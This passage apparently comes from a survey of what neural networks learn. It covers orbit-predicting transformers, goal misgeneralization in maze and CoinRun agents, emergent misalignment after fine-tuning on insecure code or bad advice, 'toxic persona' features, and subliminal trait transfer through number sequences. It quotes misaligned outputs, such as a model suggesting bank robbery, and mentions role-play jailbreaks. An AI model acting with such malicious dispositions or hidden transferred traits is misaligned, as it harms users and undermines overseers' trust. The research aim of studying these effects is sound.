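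The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each as a sequence of coordinates, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Because these states are continuous, the researchers measured the distance between two predictions instead of checking whether they were equal, and compared the result with that of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

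They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself, which by Newton's law has the size

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. Its predicted forces for our own solar system were poor. For thousands of other systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that best described the transformer's predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, including

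$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

None of the recovered laws resembles Newton's law. The same search recovered the correct law for all five samples when run on an oracle's predictions, so it could have found it here.

The oracle was given the masses, but the transformer had to infer them. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so positions alone don't identify the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The formula for that transformer's predictions, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was still wrong, so missing information about mass can't fully explain the failure.

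The formulas changed from sample to sample, so Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules for separate tasks. But a formula fitted to poor predictions may not describe any rule inside the network. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when it is fitted to noise, and a sum of sines and cosines can be the result.

### Kepler or Newton?

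Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the earlier transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The tokens started with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues searched the published network's token vectors for the direction that best matched the true coordinates, and the fit had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit into these vectors, it became four blurred clouds. A network that can't place two bodies accurately can't compute the distance between them, or the force that depends on it. The network may have stored a better map in a nonlinear form, which this linear fit would miss.

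On a simpler problem, predicting points along sine waves, they measured how this spatial map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Ten times as many bins make the error about 21 times larger, and ten times as much data makes it about 14 times smaller. The improvement slowed at larger scales, so more data might not have been a practical remedy.

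Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because nearby points have nearby values from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to accumulating errors. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the past positions during training also helped, because it taught the network to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size Liu and colleagues tried.

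Better predictions still didn't produce Newton's mechanics. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network could see. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration from its current position. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - GM\,\frac{\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

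where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. Two past positions are therefore enough, provided that the network computes something equivalent to the force. A network that can see 100 positions could instead determine the shape of the ellipse and follow it round.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and probed them for both kinds of quantity. For the ellipse, they probed for its long and short half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the place where the planet is closest to the sun and stays constant along an orbit.

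| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force, $R^2$ of the best linear probe | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ of the best linear probe | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error when predicting many steps ahead | Higher | Lower |

The network with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, but the network with the shorter context represented the force more accurately. The researchers had generated every orbit by integrating Newton's equation, so the better predictor seemed further from the process behind the data. They attribute its advantage to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Prediction accuracy was therefore not a reliable sign of which description a network had learned.

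The training data didn't favour the Newtonian description either. A single planet around a fixed sun follows an ellipse exactly, so both descriptions predict its orbit equally well. They no longer do equally well when a second heavy planet pulls the first off its ellipse, or when the task is to predict a force. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the Newtonian description would cope with situations far from its training data, but their experiments do not test this.

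Calling one network Keplerian and the other Newtonian also depends on what a linear probe can read. The sun had the same mass in every simulation, so the planet's position and velocity determined both the force and the ellipse. Both networks could have had the information needed to compute both quantities and differed only in which one they made easy for the probe to read. An $R^2$ of 0.9 for the less readable quantity is consistent with this. The researchers did not change the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit would change to match. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test of Vafa and colleagues, so their short-context network might still fail to apply Newton's law to a new task.

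### Unspoken steps in large language models

Language models are trained on text that describes Newton's law as well as on examples of its effects. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five simulated orbits, together with ten values of the force, and asked it to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, so a model could have learned the law and still not recognised that it applied. Several successors to these models have since been released.

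A different kind of evidence comes from inside a language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models compute on the way to an answer but never write down. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, they compute

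$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix in brackets describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the last representation at the same position or a later one. Averaging this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts gives $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's readout gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect words that the model might output later, even if it isn't about to output them.

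One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is among the highest-scoring words in the middle layers, which shows that the model encodes the concept. To test whether the model uses the concept to answer, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

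Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept made the answer that matched the new concept the most probable one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. If the swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

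The lens also showed a distinction that the model kept for later, as in the XOR example. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens gave "fight" a high score before the model began the second line. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was using the planned ending to choose what led up to it.

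Whether a model uses a particular representation of a concept can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the activations in both tasks, so a probe could not have predicted the difference. The model must also have another representation of the language that it uses for writing and that the swap did not change.

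The researchers also found these representations in a base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so next-token prediction is enough to produce them. Like belief states, they help with the training objective. Working out "spider" helps a model predict texts about animals, much as detecting beds helped the scene classifier.

These experiments provide little evidence about how completely the model represents the process behind its text. The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and some of its results are uninterpretable. It would miss the position of a planet, or of a disc on a board, if the model stores that position in a form unrelated to words. The part of an activation that the lens identifies never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Swaps also failed often in a broader test, where the same swap, such as replacing France with China, had to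 change the answers to several different questions. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present.

Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. A world model in Vafa and colleagues' sense consists of states and rules, so it needs those connections. A network could have all the right concepts and still combine them differently from one task to the next.

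## Can training produce aims and dispositions that its objective never named?

Some networks behave in an organised way even in situations their training never covered. For example, a network might head for the same corner of every new maze, or give malicious answers on subjects absent from its training data. We could say that such a network has acquired a goal or a character, or that it learned certain responses to its training data, which extend to similar inputs, and that "goal" and "character" are our names for the resulting pattern. These descriptions predict different behaviour. A goal should persist when the route changes, and a character should appear on every subject, but a pattern of generalisation should fade as inputs become less like the training data.

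### The coin at the end of the level

The early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely, raising reward instead of lowering a loss. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network, known as an agent, on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward.

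When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities but seemed to apply them to the wrong goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, and a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these figures don't depend on it.

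The coin may still have had a small effect. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agent missed the visible coin less often than that.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. The reward was the same in every version, so the differences in behaviour came from the situations in which the agent earned it.

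### Does the agent have a goal?

When the CoinRun agent runs to the end of a level, its behaviour fits the goals "go to the end of the level", "go to the wall" and "go right". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states without qualification that the agent learned the first. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

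The agent also has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. The two components had learned to track different things, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the whole agent. "Go right" also barely counts as a goal, since holding down one key would produce much the same behaviour.

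Mazes are a better test because each one requires a different route. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to the corner. No fixed sequence of moves would do this, so "reach the corner" is a useful description of its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for when such a description is justified. For a path $\tau$, they compare $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, its probability if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability if the agent is following fixed rules that map observations to actions. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to a goal's old position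 were goal-directed, and 0.067 for paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route. But the researchers generated these paths with simple programs, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test concerns only behaviour, and they say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to run an optimization process of its own.

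People with goals usually have fairly consistent preferences, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these in 108 maze agents. They had trained each agent to reach one kind of coloured shape, or first one kind and then another. Then they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects. If an agent's preferences are consistent, each object $A$ should have a score $s_A$ such that

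$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

For example, if three objects had scores of 2, 1 and 0, an agent would choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first target after training on a different one.

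The consistent scores are good evidence of order in the agents' behaviour, but a network that simply steers towards whatever looks most like its old targets would also produce them. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour instead, going to a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The reward didn't determine either preference, so both reflect inductive bias. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history using a model with only a few variables. For these agents, calling the pattern a goal is convenient, but it adds little to a description of which features attract them and how strongly.

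### Insecure code and malicious answers

Language models show a much wider range of behaviour, so a change in them can look more like a change of character. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on thousands of programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so insecure code alone isn't enough to cause it.

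In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not produce the effect. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

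Similar misalignment appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the effect can't just be a loss of safety training. It also appeared when researchers used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. In that setup each answer received only a numerical score, so the malicious tendency can't have come from details hidden in the text of bad examples.

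The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. In another experiment, a larger model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. It also finds that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

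The fine-tuning objective only rewards predicting the bad answers in the dataset, which a model could do without changing its behaviour on other subjects. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, which the researchers produced by adding a KL penalty for changing behaviour in other domains. The conference paper on this work, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), reports that the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations than the narrow one. Malice is not part of the objective, but training can still favour it because it is an effective way to predict the bad answers. A group of experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict these results.

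### Persona features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, or features, on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested 1,000 candidates by adding each feature's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

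In ordinary text, the most effective feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

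The researchers chose these features because they could cause misalignment, so that ability alone is weak evidence of what fine-tuning did. Subtracting them provides better evidence, because it shows that the misaligned models depended on the same directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many characters during pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text. Strengthening the representation of a bad character makes incorrect advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

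The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Measuring the representation therefore revealed a risk that the behavioural test had missed. This counts against the strict deflationary claim that facts about representations don't help to predict anything.

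In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and suppressing them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

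These interventions show that a few directions control a broad family of behaviours, but not that any direction represents a person. Researchers chose the name "persona" by interpreting the texts that activate a feature, and a direction for villainous or sarcastic writing in general could have the same effects. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of a single feature. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

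### A new character, or similarity to the training data?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the character reading in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

Suppose 1% of possible assistants are malicious and hide a flaw in half of their coding answers, while the rest write flawed code by accident in 1% of theirs. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. But if the user asks for flawed code and both kinds of assistant would comply, a flawed answer doesn't change the probability of malice. This would explain why Marks and colleagues report no broad misalignment when the prompts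 explicitly request insecure code.

That result also has a simpler explanation. A model that already follows instructions should assign insecure code a higher probability when the prompt requests it. Training would then start from a lower loss and have less to change. The comparison is therefore consistent with both explanations, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is.

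Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the rival expectation that misalignment fades with distance from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, a second language model rated how evil the answers were. Nearby prompts got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (A correlation of −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew.)

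They then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models when these were either prompted to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation for each method on a broader set of prompts.

| Model | Insecure code | Prompt to be evil | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
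| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Fine-tuning produced the expected pattern in every model, but the prompted characters showed no consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. The contrast between fine-tuning and prompting did not hold for Olmo, whose prompted character followed the same pattern as its fine-tuned one.

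The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also tried to repair the Olmo model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A single evil character shared by both models would not explain this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even when two models' directions match, different components of the network may be responsible.

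The distance result has weaknesses too. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. For three of their four datasets, the nearest prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. This was not true of the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole effect.

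Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found other signs that the effect depends on superficial details. They trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, just 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return with further training on bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check for similar differences in that experiment, although it used a different model and dataset.

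Rao and colleagues also found that their misaligned models mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful requests hardly changed. A thoroughly malicious character would probably help with harmful requests too. The evidence better fits a weaker version of the character reading, in which fine-tuning strengthens several traits and the prompt affects which ones appear. Someone who prefers to describe the results as patterns of generalisation could accept nearly all of this weaker version.

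### Traits that pass through numbers

Training can pass on a disposition through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and later researchers found it in Gemma 3.

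The numbers might contain hints of the trait, so researchers filter out explicit and subtle references to it. They also train a second student on numbers from a model without the trait, as *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains. This control shows whether fine-tuning on numbers would change the student's answers anyway.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why shared starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small step $\varepsilon\delta$ that lowers its own loss $L_T$, where $\delta = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output on some input $x$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output on $x$ with respect to the weights, the teacher's output has changed by about $\varepsilon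 J\delta$. With squared error and step size $\eta$, the student's weights therefore change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\varepsilon\, J^\top J\delta$$

The resulting change in the teacher's loss, measured on the student, is approximately

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\varepsilon\,\|J\delta\|^2 \le 0$$

To first order, imitation never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the input $x$ is.

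A model with the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ shows how imitating a teacher on one input can transfer its behavior on another. The teacher starts at weights $(0,0)$ and learns to give a higher output on the input $(1,1)$, which moves its weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and raises that output to 0.2. A student that also starts at $(0,0)$ and imitates the teacher only on $(1,0)$ ends at $(0.1, 0)$, so its output on $(1,1)$ rises from 0 to 0.1. If the student starts at $(0.5, -0.5)$ instead, the same training takes it to $(0.1, -0.5)$, and its output on $(1,1)$ falls from 0 to −0.4. Even with shared starting weights, imitation on $(1,-1)$ would transfer nothing, because the teacher and student both output 0 there.

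The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs. It doesn't establish that a noticeable trait will survive long training on sampled and filtered numbers, and it doesn't rule out transfer between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but cites a study in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

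Researchers have since proposed more specific mechanisms. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student learns nearly the same activation vector that carries the trait in the teacher, and that this vector is necessary and sufficient for the effect. The result also held when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both models, which made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on structure in the weights rather than the meaning of the data.

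*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. That explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

None of these mechanisms depends on the trait being a preference. The theorem would also apply to a change in the teacher that had no name and no obvious effect on behaviour. "Loves cats" is still a useful description, because researchers can use it to choose questions that will reveal what the student picked up. But asking for a favourite animal only tests what the student writes, not whether a liking for cats would guide its choices in other tasks.

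## Is there a single correct account of what a network learned?

Researchers still disagree about whether a misaligned model has acquired a character or a set of responses that spread to similar prompts, because both accounts fit much of the evidence. More generally, several explanations of a single network's computation can pass the same tests. Two networks trained in the same way can also score equally well despite having learned different things.

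### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data. One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that people stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The values $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$ give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 20$. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the first implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 53%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the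 value of $D$ they started the fit with.

They then trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary images, artificially altered images, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
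| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. The networks were similarly accurate on ObjectNet, but two networks gave different answers for 51% of its photographs on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary images. Some extra disagreement is expected, because networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. A larger model, pre-trained on far more images, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

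The seed also affected how strongly language models relied on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate the similarity of two sentences. All 100 networks produced ratings that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 in some networks and 0.7 in others.

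The strength of the stereotype this training teaches varies from run to run, so asking for a single answer makes little sense. The network that separates wolves from dogs might likewise rely mainly on snow with one seed and on muzzles with another, and its test score might not show the difference.

### The same outputs from different representations

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs are identical on every input, as the two skull-drawing networks showed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (*Not all solutions are created equal*, 2025) studied this in linear networks with one hidden layer, $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$, because they could describe every solution exactly.

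Suppose the correct output is $x_1$ and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Network A has the hidden representation $(x_1, 0)$, network B has $(x_1, 5x_2)$, and both output the first coordinate, so they compute the same function. Network A represents the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ identically and $(0,1)$ differently. Network B maps these three inputs to $(1,0)$, $(1,5)$ and $(0,5)$, which puts $(1,1)$ much closer to $(0,1)$ than to $(1,0)$. Someone inferring the task from which inputs the hidden layer represents as similar would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two networks.

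Braun and colleagues show that this freedom is almost unlimited. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they found weights that produce the correct outputs even though the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

The freedom largely disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. The hidden representations can then still rotate or reflect, but the similarities between them are fixed. In the example, network B would have to drop $5x_2$. Requiring small hidden activations and a small readout also fixes the similarities, but generally at different values, so the function alone still doesn't determine them.

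Good performance on new data gives no reason to prefer network A to network B, since both compute the same function. They also respond identically to noise in their inputs. They differ when noise affects the weights. If the second readout weight changes from 0 to 0.1, network B's output on $(1,1)$ shifts by 0.5, while network A's does not change. Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected loss of any optimal solution is

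$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $X$ contains their inputs, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is a sum of squared entries, and $c$ depends only on the data. Networks that tolerate noisy weights therefore have small hidden activations and a small readout, and these fix the similarities.

The researchers similarly altered a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image, though the probabilities behind those labels could have changed. Other alterations, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, preserve the function exactly and can also change how similar the hidden activations for different inputs are.

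Ordinary training does not produce representations like the elephant. Before the rearrangement, the digit network had started from small weights and learned representations that followed the classes. The theorems show which representations are possible in networks that behave identically, but not which ones gradient descent usually finds.

### How close must the outputs be?

Zhou and Klindt's theorem suggests a limit on this freedom, because under it the part of the last representation that the readout uses is linear in the latent variables. Similarly, if two classifiers with sufficiently varied classes and inputs give exactly the same probabilities, a linear map connects their last representations. But two trained networks never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities,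 as measured by KL divergence, do not guarantee similar representations.

Their proof constructs a network in which the readout vectors of several classes are arranged around a centre, each with length $\rho$, and the representation of every image points towards the vector of its own class. A second network uses the same arrangement with the classes in a different order. As $\rho$ grows, both networks assign almost all probability to the same labels, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. For some orders, though, no linear map turns one set of representations into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated this, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

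This can happen because KL divergence weights each label by its probability. Suppose one network gives "car" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a dog, and another gives it one in a billion. The difference adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, and the geometry of the last layer determines these logarithms.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how much the differences in log probability vary, which gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below about 0.00065 for a layer with 768 dimensions, like BERT's. The researchers acknowledge that the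 bound is loose, so networks may have similar representations even when $\epsilon$ is well above these thresholds.

They also trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the last layer. Two of these networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between them was above 1.1, so their outputs differed too. The pair therefore shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal outputs. Two dimensions also force the classes into a ring, where their order matters. In complete neural collapse, all class means are equally far apart, so swapping two classes only reflects the representation.

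In another experiment with artificial data, wider networks trained from different seeds had more similar outputs and representations than narrower ones. If this trend continues in large models, the differences between networks might shrink as they improve.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

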